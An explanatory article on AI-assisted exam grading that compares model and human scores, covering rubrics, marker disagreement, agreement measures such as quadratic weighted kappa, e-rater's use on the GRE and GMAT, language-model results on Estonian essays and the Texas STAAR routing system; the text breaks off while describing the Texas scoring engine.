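# AI-assisted grading with a human reviewer: comparing model and human scores and flagging disagreements

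## What the two scores are and how their agreement is measured

In AI-assisted grading with a human reviewer, a language model (a program that produces text in reply to written instructions) scores an exam answer, and a person scores or reviews the same answer. Software compares the two scores and flags the answer for another look if they differ by a large amount. The method matters most for high-stakes exams, which affect graduation, university admission or professional licensing, and for essays and other long answers that no answer key can cover.

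Researchers have worked on automated essay scoring since the 1960s. The first engine used in a large high-stakes programme was e-rater, built by the American testing organisation ETS, which began scoring essays for the GMAT, a business-school admission test, in 1999. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes systems of that generation as measuring features of a text, such as grammar and word usage, and combining them to predict the marks that people had given to earlier essays. A language model can work without those earlier essays. Its operator supplies the rubric and the answer, and the model produces a score, usually with a reason. Both kinds of system are usually tested by how closely their scores match human marks, which themselves vary.

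### Marking against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces, level by level, Estonia's rubric for the ninth-grade essay. The rubric has nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points. On one of them, the use of source texts, an essay earns 3 if it takes at least one example from the texts supplied, attributes it by quotation or paraphrase, and develops it with the pupil's own thoughts. It earns 2 if it has the same example but the attribution is muddled. It earns 1 if it only touches on the theme of the source, without a reference, and barely connects it to any thought of the pupil's own. It earns 0 if it has no relevant example.

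Punctuation is scored by counting errors: up to two earn 3 points, three or four earn 2, and five or six earn 1. Repeated errors of the same type count only once, so the marker has to decide whether two missing commas are the same mistake. Other parts of the rubric depend far more on the marker's taste. Under the rubric, the best introductions have a "captivating" title, and the best vocabulary is rich and individual without straying from standard written language. Two careful markers using these descriptions can give the same essay scores that differ by a point.

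### Why qualified markers differ

Some of the variation is error. Zhang lists kinds that researchers have documented: some markers are consistently harsh or lenient, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some let a good impression of one feature influence how they judge everything else (the halo effect). A marker's standard can also drift over days of marking, or shift because the previous few essays were unusually good. Training and monitoring can reduce all of these errors.

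Other differences are legitimate, because two graders can read the rubric correctly and still give different marks. Tes, a British education magazine, gives the example of an answer with an official mark of 18 for which an examiner could justify 17 or 19.

The true score of an answer is the average score it would get from very many qualified markers using the same rubric. If half of them would give an essay 2 and half would give it 3, its true score is 2.5, which no single marker can award on a whole-number scale. *Review of Quality of Marking Interim Report* (2013), by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describes good marking as marks that come as close as possible to candidates' "true" scores, whoever does the marking.

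Nobody can observe a true score, so examining bodies and researchers use stand-ins. Karjus and colleagues use the average of two human scores. Examination boards in England use a "definitive" mark set by one or more senior examiners. The boards add answers that have a definitive mark to an examiner's queue, typically about 5% of the total, without telling the examiner which ones they are. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used some 16.4 million records from this and similar monitoring, most of them from the 2017 summer examinations, to estimate the probability that a candidate would receive the definitive grade for a whole qualification. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for an English language and literature qualification. The probability of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 0.95 for all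 qualifications.

The measure behind the 0.52 allows only one correct mark per answer. Rhead and colleagues call this relatively stringent and accept that the definitive mark may sometimes be the mistaken one, so the figure does not show that half the marks are wrong. It also depends on how far apart the grade boundaries are. As Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* explains, closely spaced boundaries turn small marking differences into different grades, so two subjects with equally consistent markers can have different figures. Even so, the gap between mathematics and English is about what one would expect if the looser rubric leaves more room for judgement.

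### Two markers in Estonia

Averaging two markers' scores reduces random error. If the markers are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average has half the error variance of a single score. Comparing the scores is also useful, because a wide gap may mean that something has gone wrong. Neither method helps with a fault the markers share. If both overrate long essays, for example, their scores will agree and the average will be too high.

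Estonia's upper secondary school-leaving essay follows the procedure with people in every role. Candidates write about 400 words. Two markers score each essay without seeing each other's scores, and the mark is the mean of the two. If the scores differ by more than 30%, a third marker reads the essay. The mark is then the mean of the two closer scores, and the outlying score is dropped, whichever marker gave it. This last step comes from the official marking guide, as reported by Roosioks (2022) in *EstNLTK kasutamise võimalused eestikeelsete ülesannete hindamisel eksamite infosüsteemis EIS*, a University of Tartu master's thesis on the national examination software.

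How far two markers can disagree without a third marker seeing the essay depends on the scale. Each marker awards 0 to 5 on four criteria, and these scores are multiplied by five for content, four for spelling and grammar, two for style and one for structure, giving a maximum total of 60 points. Taken as a share of those 60 points, a 30% difference is 18 points. If one marker scores every criterion a full level lower than the other, their totals differ by only 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 12 points, so no third marker sees the essay.

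Because the two scores can differ that much without triggering a third review, the third-review rates count only large disagreements. In 2023, 5.5% of 7,220 essays went to a third marker and ten essays went to a fourth. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays went to a third marker and seven went to a fourth. In 2023, 69 candidates appealed, and 51% of the appeals raised the score. In 2024, 96 candidates appealed, and 60% of the appeals did. Karjus and colleagues, who obtained these figures from the Estonian education board, read them as a sign of inconsistent marking.

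The third reviews support that reading better than the appeals do. Only about one candidate in a hundred appealed, presumably those with most reason to expect a gain, so a success rate above half is weak evidence about the other candidates. The appeals do show that each year a later review raised the scores of a few dozen candidates who had already been double-marked.

Exam bodies differ in how they turn two blind scores into a final mark. Boards in England also have two examiners mark some long answers blind, and Rhead and colleagues found two rules in use. One gives the candidate the higher mark unless the two differ by more than an agreed tolerance. The other requires the second examiner to be a senior one, whose mark stands. Scores of 14 and 17, for example, would yield 15.5 in Estonia, 17 under the first English rule if the difference is within the tolerance, and either 14 or 17 under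 the second, depending on which score the senior examiner gave.

### The side-by-side record

When a model supplies one of the scores, the comparison needs a record that lets anyone see who contributed what, most naturally with one entry per criterion. The entry below is invented, but it uses the Estonian criterion on source texts.

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Use of source texts, 0–3 | Examining body's rubric |
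| Proposed score | 3 | Model |
| Reason | Example: present; source: cited; own thoughts: added | Model |
| Human score | 1 | First marker |
| Difference | +2 (proposed score minus human score) | Software |
| Flag | Yes; threshold is "more than one point" | Software, applying the examining body's threshold |
| Adjudication | 1; the essay names no source | Further marker |
| Final mark | 1 | Further marker, under the examining body's rule |
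| Log | Marker codes, times, model version, who saw which score and when | Software |

The model produces only a proposed score and a reason for it. People provide the human score, and the difference is one score subtracted from the other. If the difference is above a threshold, which someone at the examining body has to choose, the software flags the answer for another look. People then settle the difference, a step called adjudication. In this entry a person also decides the final mark, though in other arrangements a formula produces it.

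Some places already keep the human half of such a record. In the Estonian software that Roosioks describes, the marker sees an anonymous answer beside the task and types points into a box for each criterion. The model's half is easy to produce. Karjus and colleagues instructed their models to write a brief reason in keywords and then the score. They wanted the reasons mainly for finding faults in the set-up, but an adjudicator can also check such reasons. In the example, the model reported a citation, but the further marker looked for one and found none.

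Keeping the criteria separate matters because differences can cancel out in the total. If a model scores an essay two points higher than the human marker on argument and two points lower on punctuation, comparing only the totals will not flag the disagreement. Karjus and colleagues went further and submitted each essay nine times, once per criterion, so that the score for one could not affect another.

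The log has to record whether the marker gave a score before or after seeing the model's, because the next part of the calculation assumes that the two judgements are independent. Rhead and colleagues point out that measured consistency will most likely be too high if one marker already knows the other's score.

### Measuring agreement

Take ten invented answers to a question worth 1 to 4 points.

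| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Model score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two scores are identical, here six out of ten, or 60%. Agreement within one point is the share on which they differ by at most one point, here 100%. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) treats both as a single measure with an adjustable tolerance, set at zero for exact agreement and at one for agreement within one point.

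The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because most scores on a four-point scale are close to each other. If the model's ten scores were randomly reassigned among the answers, on average 74% would still fall within one point of the human score, and 28% would match it exactly.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two scores, ignoring its direction. In the example, the scores differ by one point on four answers and match on the other six, so the error is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 points. When each answer has two human scores, researchers often compare the model's score with their mean. Zero error may then be impossible, because if the humans gave 1 and 2, a model restricted to whole numbers must be at least half a point away. The direction of the differences is also worth recording. In the example, the model scored two answers higher than the person did and two lower,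 so it is neither more lenient nor harsher overall. If it had scored every answer exactly one point higher, its scores would have correlated perfectly with the human ones without matching any of them.

None of these measures allows for chance. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does, and it also gives large differences more weight than small ones. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Jacob Cohen's work of 1968, and in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) brings together it is the most common measure. The formula is

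$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here *i* is a human score, *j* is a model score and *N* is the number of score levels. *O* is the share of answers that received each pair of scores. *E* is the share expected if the two sets of scores were independent but each kept its own distribution. The weight *w* is zero for a match and grows with the square of the gap between the scores, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference.

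For the ten answers, *N* is 4, so every weight has a denominator of 9. The 9s cancel in the fraction, leaving the squared differences between the human and model scores. Four of the observed squared differences are 1 and six are 0, so their mean is 0.4. Pairing each of the ten human scores with each of the ten model scores gives the comparison for chance agreement. The squared differences across those 100 pairs add up to 170, so their mean is 1.7. QWK is then 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.76.

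A value of 1 means perfect agreement, a value near 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The labels for values between 0 and 1 are conventions that vary between papers. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) calls agreement substantial above 0.70 and strong above 0.80, while *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) calls it substantial from 0.60. Agreement in the example is substantial on either scale, but a value of 0.65 would be substantial only on the second.

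A more serious difficulty is that papers disagree about how well QWK handles skewed score distributions. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* recommends QWK partly because it is less sensitive to skew than simpler measures. *Beyond Holistic Scores* lists sensitivity to the distribution among QWK's known limitations, and *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* warns that skewed scores can make QWK misleadingly high or low. Both views are partly right, and small examples show where each applies.

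If eight in ten answers deserve a 3 and a useless model gives every answer a 3, exact agreement is 80%, but QWK is 0, which correctly reflects the model's uselessness. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) treats exact agreement as the less reliable statistic for this kind of reason.

Now suppose a person gives five answers a 2 and five a 3, and the model matches six of them and is one point out on the other four, twice in each direction. Exact agreement is 60%, agreement within one point is 100% and mean absolute error is 0.4, all as in the first example. But the scores vary less, so the mean squared difference expected by chance is only 0.5, and QWK is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. QWK has fallen from "substantial" to poor even though the model's errors are the same in number and size. A QWK is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of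 scores, and comparing QWKs from different examinations is risky.

All of these figures describe a batch of answers, whereas a flag applies to one answer, so a batch can have good figures even if none of its disagreements are flagged. With a threshold of "more than one point", none of the ten answers in the table is flagged, although the two scores differ on four of them. If the pass mark is 3, answer 5 fails on the human score and passes on the model's, and answer 8 does the reverse. Lowering the threshold to "any difference" would flag both of those answers, along with two others on which both scores give the same pass or fail result. The flagged answers are not necessarily the ones with wrong marks, since a difference does not show which score is wrong.

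### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that the same answer gets much the same score whoever marks it, and whenever. A reliable examination can still lack validity, which means that its scores measure what it is supposed to measure. For example, if a person and a model both gave one point per hundred words, they would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would not measure anyone's ability to argue.

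Critics of the Estonian essay say the genre is detached from people's actual purposes for writing. That complaint would still apply even if every pair of markers in the country agreed on every essay.

Zhang argued that agreement with human marks is not enough to justify the scores of older scoring engines, especially where nobody has shown that the human marks are valid. The same applies to language models. She proposed comparing essay scores with measures from outside the examination. The scores should correlate strongly with other measures of writing ability and less strongly with scores in mathematics or chemistry. This takes more work than computing a QWK because someone has to collect the other measures.

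Examining bodies can use a model's proposed score in four ways. In the check arrangement, the human score stands, and the model's score is used only to decide whether a second person looks at the answer. In the averaging arrangement, the final mark combines the human and model scores unless they differ too much. In the exceptions arrangement, the model marks everything, and people mark the answers it scores with low confidence or cannot handle. In the approval arrangement, the model drafts a score and a person accepts or changes it. Opponents of all four would keep the model's score out of the mark entirely.

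## The model as second marker: a check on the human score, or half of it

In both the check and averaging arrangements, a person scores every answer. When the model's score is close to the person's, the check arrangement discards the model's score, while the averaging arrangement averages it with the person's. ETS has used both on admission and language tests. Its reports are the main evidence on each, although ETS built the scoring engine and saves money when fewer people read essays.

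Both arrangements respond to the cost of a second marker. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) explain in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* that ETS had found scores based on one essay and one reader to be unreliable. ETS therefore had candidates write at least two essays and had at least two people read each one. On the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, that meant four readings per candidate. Zhang reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012, so marking that year's essays this way would have taken over 2.6 million readings.

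### The case for a check

In 2004 Brent Bridgeman, a researcher at ETS, proposed running e-rater in the background in place of the routine second reader, with the mark still coming only from people. One person would score the essay, and that score would stand if e-rater's agreed with it. If the two disagreed, a second person would read the essay, in case the first reader was tired or something in the essay had caused e-rater to score it wrongly.

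The main attraction of using the model as a check is that a person reads every essay, so a bad machine score leads at worst to an unnecessary second reading. Critics of automated scoring point out that an engine can give a high score to well-formed nonsense and a low score to brilliant but unconventional writing. Monaghan and Bridgeman accept the point about nonsense but reply that the objection assumes no human reader is involved.

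Bridgeman tested the idea on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. He used four scoring methods on one sitting to predict each person's final score from the other, which was based on at least four human readings. Because the two sittings had different essays, e-rater did not contribute to the score he was predicting.

| Scoring method at the other sitting | Human readings per essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
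|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2 | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person | 1 | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | about 1.15 | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| One person and e-rater combined | 1 | 77.7% | 94.2% |

None of the methods comes near 100% within half a point, partly because people write better on some days than on others. Adding a second human reader for every essay improved the result by 3.7 percentage points. Using the model to check the human score improved it by 2.6 points, about 70% as much, and needed a second human reader for only about 15% of essays.

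The differences between the methods are small. The gap between the best method and two human readers is 1.1 percentage points, or about 65 of the 5,950 people. Monaghan and Bridgeman give no margins of error. People who retake an admission test may also differ from those who take it once.

Averaging the human and model scores gave the best result. Monaghan and Bridgeman offered using the model only as a check as a nearly as good alternative for test users who are uncomfortable with including a machine's score in a person's mark. On these figures, the reason to prefer the check is that it keeps machine judgements out of the mark, although the result is slightly less accurate.

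### The case for averaging

By then the GMAT had been using e-rater for five years, and on that test e-rater's score counted toward the final score. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes e-rater as a second rater whose score is combined with a human rater's.

Supporters of averaging argue that using the model's score only as a check wastes information. Suppose a person gives an essay 4 and a good model gives it 3.6. When the model is only a check, the 3.6 counts as agreement and the reported score is 4. If both scores are reasonable estimates of the true score, the best guess lies somewhere between them.

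How far to trust the model's estimate depends on its reliability, which Attali and Burstein measured by comparing scores for essays on different topics. They found e-rater's scores significantly more reliable than human ones. They also found an almost perfect correlation between the human and machine true scores, meaning the correlation that would remain if neither set of scores contained random error. The usual estimate is

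$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{HM}}{\sqrt{r_{HH}\,r_{MM}}}$$

Here *r<sub>HM</sub>* is the correlation between human and machine scores on different essays, and *r<sub>HH</sub>* and *r<sub>MM</sub>* are the reliabilities of the human and machine scores. With invented values of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.70, the estimate is 0.60 ÷ √0.385, or about 0.97. So two markers can rank candidates in nearly the same order, once the noise is removed, even if the observed correlation is modest.

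Neither finding rules out a shared or systematic fault. Attali and Burstein themselves warn that scores based on essay length alone agree with human marks almost as well as human markers agree with each other, and that such a scoring system is clearly not valid. It could also look reliable, since someone who writes a long essay on one topic will probably write a long one on the next.

### The rules on three tests

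Before e-rater, two readers scored each GRE essay on a six-point scale. The essay's mark was the average of their scores unless they differed by more than one point. In that case, a third person read the essay, and the mark was the average of the two closest scores. The candidate's result was the average of the marks for the two essays, rounded up to the nearest half point.

ETS began using e-rater in 2008 to check human scores on GRE essays. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, eds., 2014), a collection of ETS studies, reports that the human score stood if e-rater's was within half a point of it. If the gap was larger, a second person read the essay and the mark was the average of the two human scores. If those two scores differed by more than a point, a third person read it too.

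Elsewhere, the same collection states that a second person reads the essay whenever the human score and e-rater's rounded score "do not agree exactly". This is the same rule, apart from ties, because GRE readers gave whole numbers and an e-rater score within half a point of a whole number rounds to that number.

The GRE seems to have moved to averaging since then. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* and Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?*, the mark is the average of the human and e-rater scores if they agree closely. If they don't, a second person scores the essay and the mark is the average of the two human scores. Both accounts are second-hand, from test-preparation companies, but they agree with each other and with a change that ETS researchers proposed in 2017.

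For the GMAT, the details also come from test-preparation companies. Syvum's *Scoring Information for GMAT Analytical Writing* says that college and university teachers did all the marking before 1999, when e-rater was added. IntelliMetric, a rival engine, later replaced e-rater. According to Experts' Global, the mark in that period was the average of the human and machine scores if they were within one point of each other; otherwise, another person read the essay.

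By 2013, according to Zhang, the e-rater engine's score counted toward the mark on the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. An ETS brochure says the engine worked alongside human raters on both writing tasks. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (2021) adds that a second human rater resolved disagreements. Zhang says only that arrangements of this kind use a preset threshold for disagreement.

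The rows below compare the rules using two hypothetical essays that the first reader scores 4. The model scores one of them 2.5, and a second reader would give it 3. The model scores the other 3.6. The first two rows follow the GRE rules, and the other two are variants.

| Rule | Human 4, model 2.5, second human 3 | Human 4, model 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Check with a half-point threshold | 3.5 | 4 |
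| Averaging; after a flag, average the two human scores | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Averaging; after a flag, average the two closest of the three scores | 2.75 | 3.8 |
| Averaging with a two-point threshold | 3.25 (no flag) | 3.8 |

Under both GRE rules the first essay gets 3.5, because a 1.5-point gap brings in the second reader and the model's score no longer counts. The rules differ on the second essay, which is not flagged. So averaging, as the GRE seems to have adopted it, counts the model's score only when it is close to the human score. With equal weights, the model can move the mark by at most half the threshold, which is a quarter of a point per essay for a half-point threshold and a full point for a two-point threshold.

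The third row gives a very different result for the first essay because it applies the rule that the GRE once used for three human readers, but with the model as one of the three. The closest two scores are then 2.5 and 3, so the first reader's 4 is discarded and the model supplies half of the mark, even though two people have read the essay. If the candidate's other essay received an undisputed 4, this difference would lower the reported score from 4 to 3.5 after the GRE's rounding.

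The weights need not be equal. In Zhang's examples, the model's score counts for one third or two thirds of the mark. On the second essay, these weights give marks of about 3.87 and 3.73, so the choice of weight matters little when the scores are this close.

### Random error and bias

Averaging reduces random error but does not remove a bias, which is an error that always goes the same way for a given kind of answer. Suppose that the human score has a random error with variance *σ<sub>H</sub>*², and that the model's score has an independent random error with variance *σ<sub>M</sub>*² and a bias of *b* points. The expected squared error of their average is

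$$\frac{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2 + b^2}{4}$$

In an invented example, the model is more consistent than a person, with an error variance of 0.16 against 0.36. The expected squared error is then 0.36 for one person's score and 0.18 for the average of two people's scores. Averaging one person's score with an unbiased model's score lowers it to 0.13, and this order fits the results of Bridgeman's trial. If the model overrates a certain kind of essay by 0.6 points, the expected squared error for those essays rises to 0.22, which is worse than with two people but still better than with one.

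The bias matters more over a whole examination. If a candidate's score is the average of two such essays, the random part of the expected squared error halves, but the bias stays the same. The expected squared error is then 0.09 with two human readers and 0.155 with one human reader and the biased model, and bias accounts for more than half of the 0.155.

Someone who wants the smallest average error could still prefer averaging the model and human scores to using a single human marker. But a candidate whose essays do not benefit from the bias can object that their competitors receive an extra 0.3 points on every essay for reasons unrelated to the quality of the writing.

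In a recent ETS study, e-rater showed a bias of this kind by scoring AI-written essays higher than human raters did. ETS explains that it trained the engine on essays by people, who usually write well overall if their language is strong, whereas AI-written essays can have excellent language and thin arguments. Averaging the two scores would pass part of that overrating on to the candidate whenever the gap between them stayed below the threshold.

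When the model's score is used only as a check, it does not count toward the mark, but a bias in the model can still affect which human scores get a second look. Suppose an essay deserves a 3 and the model gives it a 4. If the first reader correctly gives it a 3, the software flags the essay, and a second reader will probably give it a 3 as well. If the first reader wrongly gives it a 4, the two scores match and nobody looks again. A lenient model therefore leaves more of the generous errors in place than of the harsh ones. The GRE figures do not show how often a flagged mark is wrong.

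In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, ETS researchers Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) tested a biased model as a check on the human score, with the bias set to imitate an engine trained on weaker candidates. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the resulting marks for the writing section agreed more closely with all-human scoring, presumably because more essays received a second human reading. Overall agreement could still hide the effect on a small group of candidates whose generous marks the model had confirmed.

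### Why the GRE began with a check

By 2012 a common view was that a machine could serve as the second reader on high-stakes tests once there was more evidence that it was fair. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2024) reports this as the conclusion of studies connected with a scoring competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored that year. Williamson, Xi and Breyer's 2012 framework set out ETS's criteria for deciding when a scoring engine was good enough. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection reports how e-rater performed on more than 750,000 GRE issue and argument essays from 2006 and 2007.

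| Criterion | Limit | E-rater's result on the GRE |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation and QWK with human scores | At least 0.70 | Met overall on both tasks |
| Shortfall from the agreement between two people | No more than 0.10 | Met overall; on the issue task, the correlation was 0.06 higher than between two people |
| Difference from the average human score | No more than 0.15 standard deviations | 0.01 on the issue task, 0.02 on the argument task |
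| The same difference within any subgroup | No more than 0.10 standard deviations | As large as 0.60 for candidates from China and 0.18 for African American candidates |

Three further criteria have no numerical threshold. The features the engine measures must suit the rubric, its scores must relate to outside measures such as grades about as well as human scores do, and a simulation must show how replacing a human score with the engine's would change reported results.

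A correlation of 0.70 is not especially demanding, because a model can reach it while accounting for only about half of the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). The second criterion is stricter when human markers agree well. If two people's scores correlate at 0.90, the model's correlation with a person has to reach 0.80.

E-rater's generic version, which applies one formula to every topic, met the limits overall but exceeded the limit on average differences for 37 of the 139 argument topics. ETS preferred this version anyway because it was easier to run and maintain.

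E-rater gave candidates from China much higher scores than the human markers did. The ETS researchers warned that simply averaging the scores could introduce serious bias, so they recommended using e-rater as a check on the human score instead. They chose the half-point threshold because, at that setting, no subgroup's difference was large enough to breach the criterion.

With that protection, ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second reader, compared with about 15% in Bridgeman's trial. The narrow threshold probably explains much of the increase. Even so, a candidate's two essays would need 2.88 readings on average, down from four, which saves about 730,000 readings a year for 655,000 candidates.

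The simulated marks used fewer readers but correlated with two other measures at least as well as marks from two or more people did. The correlation with scores on the GRE's verbal section was 0.62 for both, and the correlation with undergraduate grades was 0.22 for the simulated marks and 0.20 for the others.

Bridgeman later argued for replacing the check he had proposed. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) made the case for combining human and machine scores instead, both for each essay and for the section as a whole. They compared six ways of computing the score on six samples of essays, some from ordinary test sittings and some from special validity studies. They concluded that the evidence supported combining the scores, which had also done better than the check in the 2004 trial.

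If the GRE now averages the human and e-rater scores, the objection from the subgroup results still applies, and a half-point threshold would only partly answer it. Suppose the human score is accurate. If e-rater overrates the essay by a full point, the gap exceeds the threshold and e-rater's score is excluded. If it overrates the essay by 0.4 points, its score still counts and raises the mark by 0.2.

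Averaging also changes what an examining body has to tell people. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of automated scoring for French language certificates, reports a recommendation that examiners look at how automation affects the accuracy of decisions and what they must disclose for people to interpret the scores properly. A university can treat a GRE writing score as the judgement of one or two people if the model is only used to check the human score, but not if the model's score is averaged into the result.

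### Language models and the Estonian essays

The Estonian study tested whether language models could act as second markers when given only the rubric and the essay. Karjus and colleagues used 1,545 essays from a trial examination in spring 2024, 781 by ninth-graders and 764 by twelfth-graders. Each essay had two human scores. The table below gives totals on the study's unweighted scale of 0 to 27. Bias is the model's average score minus the human average, and error is the mean absolute error. The human markers averaged 16.08 points in ninth grade and 13.92 in twelfth.

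| Model | Grade | Error | Bias | Within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ninth | 2.66 | +0.46 | 67% |
| o4-mini | Ninth | 2.68 | 0.00 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ninth | 2.94 | +1.71 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | Twelfth | 4.97 | +4.68 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, with instructions to be less lenient | Twelfth | 4.69 | +4.27 | 39% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Ninth | 2.95 | −1.11 | 61% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Twelfth | 3.35 | +1.73 | 55% |
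| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ninth | 4.24 | −3.66 | 46% |

Karjus and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 as a proof of concept and did not try to find the best one. Their figures are useful mainly for showing how much results from the same method can vary. Gemini 2 Flash was harsher than the human markers in ninth grade and more lenient in twelfth. GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the human markers in both grades, and far more so in twelfth, where instructions not to be lenient made little difference. An examining body cannot assume that a model will show the same bias on one paper as on another.

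The last column somewhat overstates the models' agreement with the human markers. Karjus and colleagues set the bottom of the human range by adding up the lower of the two human scores on each criterion, and the top by adding up the higher. If one marker gives 3 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6. Even so, only 36% to 68% of the models' totals fell inside it. The paper's closing statement that the models always stay within the human range conflicts with these results.

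Two of the models clearly fail ETS's limit on average differences, which is 0.15 standard deviations. A bias of 4.68 points would meet that limit only if the scores had a standard deviation of at least 31 points, and on a scale of 0 to 27 it cannot exceed about 13.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro fails in ninth grade for the same reason, and GPT-4.1 still fails in twelfth grade with harsher instructions. O4-mini has no average bias and passes easily, but its total on a typical essay was still 2.68 points away from the human average, or about a tenth of the scale.

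A large bias could also go unflagged under Estonia's current threshold for a third marker, which is 30%, or 8.1 points on the 27-point scale. If a person gives a twelfth-grade essay 14 and GPT-4.1 is lenient by its average amount, the model's score is about 18.7, and the 4.7-point gap raises no flag. Averaging the two scores would give the essay about 16.3, while using the model only as a check would leave it at 14.

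Lowering the threshold to four points would flag that essay and many others, mostly because the model is lenient and not because the marker made a mistake. Correcting the bias first makes more sense. If the model scores 4.68 points too high on average, software can subtract 4.68 from each of its scores before comparing them with the human scores. This corrects the average for that paper, but it cannot correct a bias that affects only some essays.

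Karjus and colleagues include this kind of calibration in the workflow they propose for real examinations. Experts first mark a set of essays not used to develop the system. The examining body then uses these marked essays to choose a model for each criterion, which need not be a language model. In the study, statistical tools that counted features such as spelling corrections and rare words did as well as or better than the language models on the five language criteria. Part of their advantage is that they can give fractional scores, which can be closer to the average of two human marks.

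The chosen models then score the incoming essays, and the software adjusts their scores if necessary. In one version of the next step, a model replaces one of the two human markers, and a human moderator resolves large differences between the two scores. Karjus and colleagues say this leaves the final decision to a human, which they consider necessary under European law.

The proposal doesn't say whether the model's score would count toward the mark or only serve as a check on the human score. Estonia's present system averages the two scores when they are close. If the new one did the same, a formula would set the mark on every unflagged essay, with half of it coming from the model, and a moderator would decide only the flagged ones. If the model's score were only a check, a person would decide the mark on every essay, which fits the authors' stated principle better.

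A system may also need recalibration after it goes into use. In *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, Wang and von Davier (2014) called for a consistent way to detect changes in the severity of both kinds of marker over time. Karjus and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's scoring performance can also shift from one update to the next. If a model became half a point more lenient between two examination sessions, averaging its scores with the human ones would raise unflagged marks by about a quarter of a point. If the model were used only as a check, the first sign would be a change in the number of flags.

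The model now accounts for very little of the cost. Scoring each of the ninth-grade essays nine times with GPT-4.1 cost about $20 in total, or less than three cents per essay. Nearly all the rest is for human reading, which both arrangements require for every answer. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* attributes the TOEFL's price, about $230 in 2021, to that requirement. Any further large saving would require scoring some answers without a human reader.

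## The model marks first and people mark the doubtful answers

In the exceptions arrangement, the model scores every answer, and people mark only those that it is likely to score wrongly or cannot handle. The model's score becomes the final mark on the rest, where the law allows a mark without a human decision. Supporters say this puts human time where the model is weak, because a person who reads a routine answer will usually give it the same score as the model. Candidates also get their results sooner because people read far fewer answers.

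Texas has used this arrangement for its state school tests, known as STAAR, since December 2023. The results can decide whether a pupil graduates or has to take remedial classes, and they determine schools' A–F ratings. The state can replace a district's elected school board after several years of poor results. A redesign in 2023 gave the tests six to seven times as many written answers, according to the Austin Chronicle. The Texas Education Agency told the paper that it had about 15,000 scorers in 2023, hired almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, and saved about $9.8 million. Scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results, an agency spokesman says in KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

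Like e-rater, the Texas engine works from answers that people have already scored. It is not a language model that follows written instructions, but routing doubtful answers to people would work in much the same way with one.

### How Texas routes an answer

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study of the reading and writing tests, gives the fullest account of the method. It reports the work of Cambium Assessment, which supplies the scoring engine, so it is largely a company's evaluation of its own product.

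Cambium first trains the engine on answers that people scored in earlier field tests. The engine measures meaning as well as features such as spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing. Two human readers each give an essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for language conventions, and their scores add up to a total out of 10. The engine likewise has two models for each trait, one trained on each reader's scores. Each model produces a probability for every possible score, and the engine reports the most probable sum.

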